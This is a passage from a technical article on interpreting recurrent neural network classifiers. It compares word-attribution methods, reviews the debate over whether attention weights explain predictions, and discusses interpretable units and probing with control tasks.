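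Methods that all work as designed can give "bad" a score of +1, 0 or −1 in the phrase "not bad". The score is +1 if the method measures how much the output falls when "bad" is replaced, 0 if it averages the word's effect over every order in which the words can be added, and −1 if it measures the word's effect without "not".

### Finding the influential words

Researchers test attribution methods in situations where they know part of the answer or can check the scores against the network's behaviour.

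In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) measured how deleting words changed the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film review sentences into five classes. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. They removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the word that most supported the correct label. From misclassified sentences, they removed the words that most opposed the correct label. They reported the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, is 100.

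In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tested explanation methods without deleting words, because deletion produces broken sentences. They shuffled sentences from different texts, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each group. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a text with the label the network had predicted. In a second test, a network read the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence and predicted whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. When the network was right, the highest-ranked word should be the verb's subject.

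The table gives the results for LSTMs. The first two columns are from Arras and colleagues, and the other three are hit rates in percent from Poerner and colleagues. LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' variant of LIME, samples unbroken substrings of up to six words because recurrent networks are sensitive to word order.

| Method | Deleting supporting words | Deleting opposing words | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
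|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 | 67 | 25 | 63 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 85 | 60 | 78 |
| Occlusion (change in logit) | 96 | 50 | 74 | 60 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | – | – | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 | – | – | – |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 70 | 22 | 27 |

The squared gradient does badly in both studies, and on Yelp it finds a suitable word less often than random choice does. LRP with the 2017 gate rule is at or near the top in nearly every column of their results. Its developers ran the deletion tests themselves, so the independent result from Poerner and colleagues is more valuable.

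Occlusion does very well in the deletion test, which is unsurprising because that test measures the same thing that occlusion does, but it barely beats chance on the hybrid Yelp reviews. Poerner and colleagues suspect that a review contains too many relevant words for removing one to make much difference. This fits their finding that occluding three neighbouring words at a time raises the hit rate from 74% to 93%.

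LIMSSE has the best results on hybrid documents but fails on subject-verb agreement, where it is right 67% of the time, compared with 66% for always choosing the word just before the verb. Its substrings of at most six words are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject. A method that works for topic or sentiment may therefore be useless for a network that relies on long-range structure.

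Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared gradient methods, methods that alter the input and methods that fit a simpler model, on three tasks and for convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers. They found that gradient-based explanations did best overall. This is hard to reconcile with the results above, but the evaluations didn't measure the same thing. Besides faithfulness, they scored how consistent each method was across networks and texts and how well it agreed with words that people had marked as important, which is evidence only of plausibility.

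### Words that act on other words

Most of these tests reward a method for finding one important word. Negation needs at least two, and the rankings are less stable there.

Arras and colleagues devised a simple test in 2019. They trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit to find two particular numbers in a sequence and add them, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. In addition, the scores should follow both numbers. In subtraction, they should rise with the first and fall with the second, so the correlations should be close to +1 and −1. Occlusion, gradient times input, LRP and contextual decomposition were all nearly perfect on addition. On subtraction only two of them remained reliable:

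| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 |

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network was never trained on a sequence with only one of the two numbers, and that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated. The test also supports their gate rule. Even on addition, the correlation with the first number was only 0.29 when they split the relevance equally between gate and signal, and 0.01 when they split it proportionally. But each number in the subtraction task contributes its own value, so the task doesn't show how the methods score a word like "not", which may only change the effect of another word.

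Bastings and colleagues tested something closer to that. They added artificial tokens to real datasets and changed the labels so that the tokens determined them. They then checked that the network had learned the rule, which it applied with at least 99.8% accuracy, and measured what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. In the simplest version a single token determined the label. In another version that token counted only if a second, otherwise meaningless token was also present. In the third the label depended on the order of two tokens. These are the results for an LSTM on IMDB reviews:

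| Method | Single token | Token that needs a second one | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A method that scores perfectly on single words may therefore do worse on pairs. The ranking of methods also depends on the architecture. For BERT, a Transformer, gradient length was the best method by a wide margin, while gradient times input found only 29 to 59% of the planted tokens. Each figure comes from one training run. The study also didn't include LRP or contextual decomposition, so it can't show whether the gate rule loses the second token. Bastings and colleagues mention a study by Madsen and colleagues that removed words from LSTM inputs step by step and also found that the best method depends on the task.

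Hao's results show that how well a scoring method works can depend on how the network computes its answer. Two of the hand-built networks classify every string identically, but one counts pairs while the other steps through the states of a small automaton. Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol until no pair was left. The best possible choice of symbols removes 42.7% of a string on average, and random choice removes 96.1%. Integrated gradients removed 47.5% on the counting network and 94.9% on the automaton network, and LRP removed 64.3% and 96.0%. Only occlusion did much better than chance on both, removing 61.8% and 52.6%. We would therefore need to know how a network works to choose a suitable method, but the method is supposed to help us find that out.

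Murdoch and colleagues report much better results for contextual decomposition than the subtraction test suggests. In their example, "used to be my favorite", only their method marked "favorite" as positive. They then compared the scores each method gave to positive and negative passages in film reviews where a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

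This comparison favours methods that, like contextual decomposition, score a phrase mostly as if it stood alone. Such a method should score "favorite" as positive, while a method that measures the word's effect in its context might reasonably score it as neutral or negative, just as "bad" in "not bad" can score +1. Murdoch and colleagues also compared word scores with the weights of a bag-of-words model, and contextual decomposition did well there too, with a correlation of 0.76 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Arras and colleagues consider that comparison inadequate because a bag-of-words model ignores the context that the LSTM can use.

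The interaction scores are more informative. Murdoch and colleagues calculated them for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting" by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the negated words from the score of the whole phrase. Scores for negated negative phrases and negated positive phrases separated clearly under contextual decomposition but overlapped around zero under occlusion. The separation is good evidence that the LSTM did not simply add the words' contributions, though it doesn't identify the units or gates responsible.

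### Software

Maintained libraries include LIME, SHAP, Captum (for PyTorch) and Zennit (for LRP), and the Language Interpretability Tool can display several methods side by side. Support for recurrent classifiers depends mainly on the method. LIME and the model-agnostic parts of SHAP work with any architecture because they only need a function that returns predictions. Gradient methods need a network that the software can differentiate, which includes networks with standard LSTM and GRU layers.

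LRP is harder because it needs a rule for every operation, including the product of gate and signal. A standard LSTM layer processes the whole text in one call, so a library can't easily attach rules to the gates inside it, and the user may have to rewrite the layer step by step. DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline text, has the same difficulty. According to Arras and colleagues, its inventors didn't design it to handle products.

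Software that lacks a gate rule may still return plausible scores. Arras and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of methods that used ordinary gradients at the products, which breaks the conservation of relevance, and they regard the comparison's results for recurrent networks as inconclusive. The inventors of LRP for LSTMs and of contextual decomposition have released their research code, which is a safer starting point but also needs checking. Arras and colleagues changed one line in the contextual decomposition code so that a phrase no longer included the word after it, and the method's results improved in all their experiments.

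### From scores to a rule

Even correct scores describe only one text. The Shapley values for "good not bad" are 0.81, 1 and 0. A bag-of-words model with these weights would produce the same output and the same Shapley values for that text. But on "bad" alone, it would output 0, while the toy network outputs −1. Bastings and colleagues note more generally that word scores show neither the logic of a model nor the interactions between its inputs.

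In a 2019 paper, Arras and colleagues combined negation words with positive words, had their LSTM classify the pairs, and averaged the LRP scores for the label "negative". The negation scored +2.5 and the positive word −1.4. With an intensifier in between, as in "not very good", the scores were +2.7, −0.3 and −2.0. So LRP does credit negations in this network, despite the gate rule.

These scores could mean that the network reverses the positive word, or that it treats the negation as a strongly negative word and adds the two up. The negations were neutral by themselves, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Negated negative words can help distinguish the two, because a reversal should make them more positive. Arras and colleagues tested such pairs and found that the network classified 81% as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. They suspect that phrases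 of this kind are rarer in the training data. The network had not learned a general rule of reversal, and the heatmaps for "not good" did not show this.

The published averages also leave out the cases where negation failed. Of the original pairs with positive words, the network classified 60% as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Arras and colleagues kept only the five negation words that worked often enough, and from those pairs only the 213 that the network classified as negative. This is a sensible way to study successful negation, but it can't show how far the pattern extends. When they tried single sentences, the network took the negation into account in "neither a must-see film" but classified "never a must-see film" as very positive.

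## Attention weights as explanations

Some recurrent classifiers have an attention layer between the hidden states and the readout. This layer computes a weight for every position in the text as part of making the prediction. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so researchers often printed them as a heatmap and took the darkest words to be the reason for the label. In 2019 two papers found this practice unreliable. A third disputed part of their evidence, and researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain predictions.

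### How an attention layer works

The layer usually sits on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which consists of two LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions. The hidden state $h_t$ joins their two states at position $t$. The forward LSTM has read everything up to that token, and the backward LSTM everything from the end of the text back to it. In the common additive version, the layer computes a score $s_t$ for each position, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_t$ with a softmax, and passes the weighted average $c$ of the states to the readout:

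$$s_t = u^\top \tanh(W_a h_t + b_a), \quad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \quad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

With two labels, the logit is then a sum over positions:

$$w^\top c + b = b + \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w^\top h_t)$$

The heatmap shows only $\alpha_t$. The other factor, $w^\top h_t$, determines which label a position supports and how strongly. If that factor is the same at every position, the weights do not affect the logit, because they sum to 1.

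A two-word text is enough to separate the weight of a position from the importance of its word. Replace each LSTM with a running sum in which "good" counts 1 and "food" counts 0, let the readout add the two sums, and suppose that the attention layer puts 0.9 of the weight on the second position:

| Position | Forward sum | Backward sum | $w^\top h_t$ | $\alpha_t$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
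| good | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The logit is 1.1, and 0.9 of it comes through the position of "food". But the state there contains a 1 only because the forward sum carried it over from "good". With the weights held fixed, replacing "food" with "the" leaves the logit at 1.1, while replacing "good" with "the" reduces it to 0. Swapping the two weights gives 1.9, which is still positive. If the readout used only the forward sum, the logit would be 1 for any weights.

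### Other scores and other weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained attention-based bidirectional LSTMs on reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and inference tasks. They first tested whether attention ranks words in the same order as gradients and occlusion. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.44 means the rankings agree on about 72% of pairs.

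They also trained a network without context, in which the state at each position depends only on the word there. The ranges below cover the two predicted labels:

| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, occlusion | No context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDB | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
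| Discharge summaries, diabetes or not | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |

Attention agrees with gradients much better in the network without context, as the two-word example would predict. (The gradients leave out any effect that a word has by changing the attention weights, since Jain and Wallace held those fixed.)

In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the attention layer had put most of its weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction.

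They measured how far apart two sets of weights are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to 0.69. Summaries that the network classified as diabetic were an exception. Moving the weights did change the output for these, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

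### Removing the positions with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and ran the readout again. Their main networks used bidirectional GRUs, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. They tested the last attention layer on topic and star-rating datasets with five or ten labels.

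Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of texts neither removal changed the predicted label. Serrano and Smith partly attribute this to redundancy, since any of several sentences may be enough to identify a question about sport. Redundancy would make any ranking do poorly on this test, so these figures alone are weak evidence against attention weights as explanations.

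Serrano and Smith removed states one at a time until the label changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every network with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order changed the label with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better. A likely reason is that the derivative of the logit with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $w^\top h_t$, a factor that an attention heatmap omits. Multiplying it by $\alpha_t$ gives the position's actual contribution to the logit.

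The amount of context mixed into each state also affected the results. When attention was applied directly to all the words, recurrent networks often kept their decision until most of the states had been removed. Convolutional networks, which mix in only two neighbours on each side, changed their decision much sooner, and networks without an encoder changed theirs even sooner. In the networks without an encoder, attention ranked the positions about as well as gradients did, or better.

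### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's results on correlation but object to the alternative weights. An attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace disconnected the layer and chose new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 numbers to produce a single score, and it would be surprising if only one combination worked.

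They therefore trained complete networks to act as adversaries. The adversary $a$ has to match the predictions $\hat y_b$ of an ordinary network $b$ on all texts while its attention weights move away from those of $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities, KL grows as the two sets of weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence counts.

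This is much harder than adjusting the weights text by text, but it still worked on sentiment. One IMDB adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 and an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts found. On the diabetes summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think the earlier search considerably exaggerated how easy it is.

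They also trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and combined its outputs using weights fixed in advance. If the LSTM's weights identify important words, this network should benefit from borrowing them. The table gives F1 scores:

| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
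| LSTM | all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second row is a baseline that the earlier work lacked. If equal weights do almost as well as trained ones, the network hardly needs attention, and we can't learn much by changing the weights. The difference was below 0.01 on the two news datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both. One of them, the hockey and baseball set, had produced the weakest correlations among Jain and Wallace's text classification datasets. The correlations on the other three datasets shown above are still only 0.27 to 0.45.

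The weights borrowed from the LSTM help the word-by-word network on all four datasets, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But the LSTM computes them after processing the whole review in both directions, so it could put more weight on positive words whenever it has identified the review as positive. The weights would then pass that classification to the word-by-word network. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens or whether the weights really rank the words by importance.

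The adversary's poor results are also ambiguous, because an adversary is a separate network with its own hidden states. It could collect the sentiment of a review in the state at "was" and put the attention weight there. Those weights would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was", but they would correctly locate the state that the adversary's readout relies on.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the ordinary network with eight random seeds. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank the weights changed little, so the adversarial weights there fall well outside normal variation. For discharge summaries without diabetes, changing the seed alone changed the weights a lot, so the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those texts are less remarkable.

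### Hidden states that resemble each other

If shuffling the attention weights barely changes the output, the hidden states being averaged may be similar. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each of a text's hidden states and their mean. A conicity of 1 means all the states point the same way. For ordinary LSTMs with attention, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions.

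A cosine of 0.69 is still an angle of about 46 degrees, so the states are far from identical. The weights become irrelevant only if the states agree along the readout vector $w$, which conicity doesn't measure. Better evidence comes from what happened when Mohankumar and colleagues trained the network to keep conicity low. They added the conicity, times a constant, to the training loss:

| Yelp reviews | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM trained for diversity |
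|---|---|---|
| Conicity | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Attention on punctuation | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Correlation of attention with gradients | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Punctuation makes up only 11% of the tokens in these reviews, but the ordinary network gives it a far larger share of the attention weight. A full stop is unlikely to be the reason for a good rating, but the hidden state at that position may well summarise the sentence before it. With the diversity training, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary network, and removing the most heavily weighted positions changed the label sooner.

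However, the heatmap then describes a different network, so this method can't be used to explain an existing classifier. The retrained network was also less accurate on other datasets, by 1.8 points on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and nearly 5 on a question-answering task.

### Which claims survive

The two sides partly mean different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that identifies the inputs responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that a plausible account may be enough for some purposes, in which case a second heatmap doesn't invalidate the first. They add that only human evaluation can show whether an account is plausible, and neither paper includes one. Mohankumar and colleagues asked people to compare heatmaps, and the participants preferred those from the diversity-trained network on 72% of Yelp reviews, which is evidence only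 of plausibility.

Attention on a recurrent encoder does not seem to rank words faithfully, and nothing in the reply shows otherwise. How badly it fails depends on the measure. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including hundreds with weights near zero, so Mohankumar and colleagues consider it misleading. They also used Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the large weights. For an ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews.

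Agreement with other methods is also a doubtful standard. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five attribution methods and found no strong correlation with any of them. But in a Transformer, the five often disagreed with each other too. On IMDB, attention correlated better with DeepLIFT (τ = 0.25) than integrated gradients did (τ = 0.14). Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this test. Their argument is weaker for LSTMs, where the methods agreed substantially more.

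Attention weights give an informative but noisy ranking of hidden states, and $\alpha_t\,(w^\top h_t)$ is the better number to report. It takes almost no extra computation, and its sum over $t$ equals the logit minus the constant $b$. It still doesn't show which words contributed to a hidden state. For that, Bastings and Filippova, whose argument Neely and colleagues summarise, recommend attribution methods built for the purpose, which can be run through the attention layer and the LSTM together.

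Jain and Wallace are also right in their narrower conclusion that a high weight on "waste" doesn't show that the network would have made a different prediction if the weight had been elsewhere. The stable weights on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and the gains from reusing them in another model contradict the broader claim that attention weights are meaningless.

No later work has settled the debate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested, noting that most earlier tests used encoder classifiers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a large language model told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the average attention on "Do not" was 0.006 both when the model obeyed and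 when it failed.

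## Reading the hidden state and testing the reading

Attributions and attention weights rank words or positions, but they don't describe what the network stores between one word and the next. In the toy network with the negation marker, $m$ holds the score so far and $n$ is 1 directly after "not", which fully describes the hidden state. A reader could guess this by plotting the two numbers over a few reviews. Such guesses are harder to make in a real network and more likely to be wrong. A unit's value may only happen to correlate with a feature of the text, or the unit may store that feature accurately without affecting the prediction.

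### Units with a recognisable meaning

The best-known examples come from language models, which predict the next character or word of a text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained such models on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell. One cell's value started high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the line break, so it tracked position in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and the value of another rose with the indentation of the code.

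The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the error signal reached back at most 100 characters during training. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. An LSTM can hold a value this long only if the forget gate stays close to 1, so they also counted how often each gate was above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells add up what comes in and lose hardly anything. No forget gate was consistently near 0.

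Coloured text can't show whether the network uses the quotation cell to close its quotations. There is stronger evidence for a unit that tracks sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon reviews, without any sentiment labels. They then ran it on labelled film reviews and trained a logistic regression on its final memory cells. A threshold on one unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they fixed this unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, the reviews were mostly positive or negative to match.

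From the small difference in accuracy, Radford and colleagues concluded that this one number holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains. That doesn't follow, because other units could hold the same information as well. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by training new classifiers with and without the unit:

| Cells given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
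|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit barely changes accuracy. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. So the unit is a good summary of information that many other units also carry. However, they removed it only from the input of the new classifier. The LSTM ran unchanged, and the sentiment unit could still influence the other units at every byte, so the table doesn't show how the LSTM would behave without it.

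Their other experiment gives a reason to be cautious about final states in general. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. Using all 4,096 cells, accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, roughly what a classifier would get by labeling every sentence positive. On IMDB, where the texts are about ten times as long, one added word lowered accuracy by only about a point, but ten added sentiment words lowered it to 50 to 53%. A score that builds up over the length of a review would explain the difference, since a single word would then have more to outweigh. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the cells over the whole text instead of using the last value, the added words did little harm, though accuracy on the three collections of short texts was lower even without them.

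### Visual tools

Browsing thousands of units by eye is slow, and two research tools try to speed it up. LSTMVis, built by Strobelt and colleagues, lets the user start from a phrase instead of a unit. The user marks the phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the units that stay above that threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large dataset for other passages where the same units are active together, and displays annotations such as parts of speech next to the matches. If nearly all the matches are noun phrases, the user can hypothesize that these units respond to noun phrases. The user still has to notice the matches that don't fit.

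Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, present a tool called RNNVis, which assigns words to units by calculation. It measures the expected change of a unit given a word. Every time the word $w$ occurs in a set of texts, the tool records how much the hidden state changes at that token, and then takes the average:

$$\hat s(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\,w_t = w} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

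where $N_w$ is the number of occurrences. Entry $i$ of this vector is the response of unit $i$ to the word, and the words with the largest responses, positive or negative, serve as the unit's label. For an LSTM, the tool uses the memory cell instead of $h$.

The average is easy to compute, but it removes context. From a starting score of 0, "bad" changes the toy network's score by −1, or by +1 after "not". If one "bad" in ten follows a "not", the expected change is −0.8. The label "responds to negative words" is then correct but omits the reversal. RNNVis can also plot the spread of the responses, but its bands run from the 9th to the 91st percentile and would miss a reversal that affects one occurrence in twenty.

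Ming and colleagues found that each word changes almost every unit and that each unit responds to many words, so their tool sorts units and words into matching clusters. For a GRU with 50 units, trained on 20,000 short Yelp reviews, two clusters separated positive from negative words. But obvious negative words such as "worst" were missing from the display, so one of the researchers checked the data and found that positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. After they balanced the dataset and retrained, "worst" and "rude" appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the balancing could have changed the test set too. The tool helped find a fault in the training data, which is easier than explaining how the GRU combines words.

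### Why most units resist labels

In a linear recurrent network, individual units have no special status. Suppose the update is $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ and the logit is $w^\top h_T$, and let $Q$ be any rotation of the hidden-state space. If a second network starts from $Qh_0$ and uses the matrices $QAQ^\top$ and $QB$ and the readout vector $Qw$, its state is $Qh_t$ at every token and its logits are the same. Sentiment that is in a single unit in the first network may be spread over all the units in the second. The training loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so it is the same for both networks.

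In a GRU or LSTM, the gates and the tanh act on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden state would change the computation. This is probably why a few units are readable, but a concept doesn't have to have its own unit. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, for example, reports that a single direction, which is a weighted combination of many units, mostly captures sentiment in a range of language models.

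A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, along nearly perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out other causes. The features may be exactly perpendicular but rotated away from the units, as in the linear example, or they may not correspond to directions at all.

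Readable units may not be the ones that matter. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how strongly each unit's response depended on the class of the image, and how much accuracy fell when they switched the unit off. Strongly selective units were no more important than the others. In networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the correlation between selectivity and importance was even negative, at −0.428, though nearly all of that came from the early layers.

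The result has held up only partly. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later study confirmed it for single units but found that selective units did seem beneficial when many were removed together. Redundant units can each look unimportant when removed alone, just as redundant words do under occlusion. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks don't need selective units and that learning them can even impair performance, and similar results exist for language networks. These findings suggest that a unit's readability is not evidence of its importance, though a particular readable unit may still be important.

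### Training a probe

If information is spread over many units, we can let a classifier find it. Such a classifier is called a probe. First, we run the trained network on many texts, without changing its weights, and save the hidden state at each token. Next, we label each saved state with the property of interest, such as whether one of the last three words was "not". We then train the probe to predict the label from the state. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

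$$\hat p_t = \sigma(u^\top h_t + c)$$

where training adjusts only $u$ and $c$. Finally, we measure its accuracy on texts that the probe has not been trained on. The vector $u$ is the probe's direction: the probability rises as the state moves along it.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 95% of tokens have no "not" before them, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. Another important baseline is a probe on an untrained network with random weights, because even random updates carry forward some information about recent words.

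Researchers can also use probes to decide between hypotheses about how a network computes something. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes and colleagues trained GRUs to calculate the value of nested expressions such as "(8 − (5 − 2))". A network could work out the inner bracket first while storing the 8, or it could keep a running total and track whether to add or subtract the next number. After "(8 − (5", the first strategy has a current value of 5 and the second a running total of 3. They worked out the values each strategy would need at every token and trained probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to predict them. The probes predicted the values for the running-total strategy better.

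This is a stronger use of a probe than testing whether a property is present, because the two hypotheses predict different numbers from the same text. But a good fit still shows only that the totals can be read from the state. The task also resembles the problem of negation, because in the running-total strategy a minus sign before a bracket changes how the network counts the numbers inside it.

### When the probe does the work

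A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that the network never learned. Suppose the network stores nothing about parts of speech, but each hidden state identifies the current word. A large probe could still score well by memorising each word's part of speech, for example, that "food" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

Hewitt and Liang designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. "Food" might always have label 7 and "eat" label 2. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

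$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of 5 points, and its 97% would be weak evidence about the network. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still takes low selectivity to mean that we can't tell whether a probe has used relevant structure.

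A weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on them depends on the network as well as on the probe. A hidden state that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random label easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the hidden state. It tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real parts of speech. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

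*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. The measure is the fewest bits one person would need to send the labels to another if both already had the hidden states. The message is short if the property is easy to read from the states, but longer if the probe has to memorise a dictionary, because the dictionary counts towards the message's length. The paper reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe's size.

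Random labels for single words are less useful as a control for a running score, which depends on the whole text so far. A closer control would give each vocabulary word a random value and train a probe to predict the running total of these values. If this probe did as well as one trained to predict the sentiment so far, the network would be keeping general word counts, and sentiment would be just one of many totals a probe could read from them. Jiang (2026) makes a related point in *Refit the Probe*. Bracket nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any state that contains both counts.

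### Removing a unit or a direction

A probe shows that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, we have to change the state and observe the output. The simplest way is ablation, which fixes a unit at zero or at its average value while the network runs.

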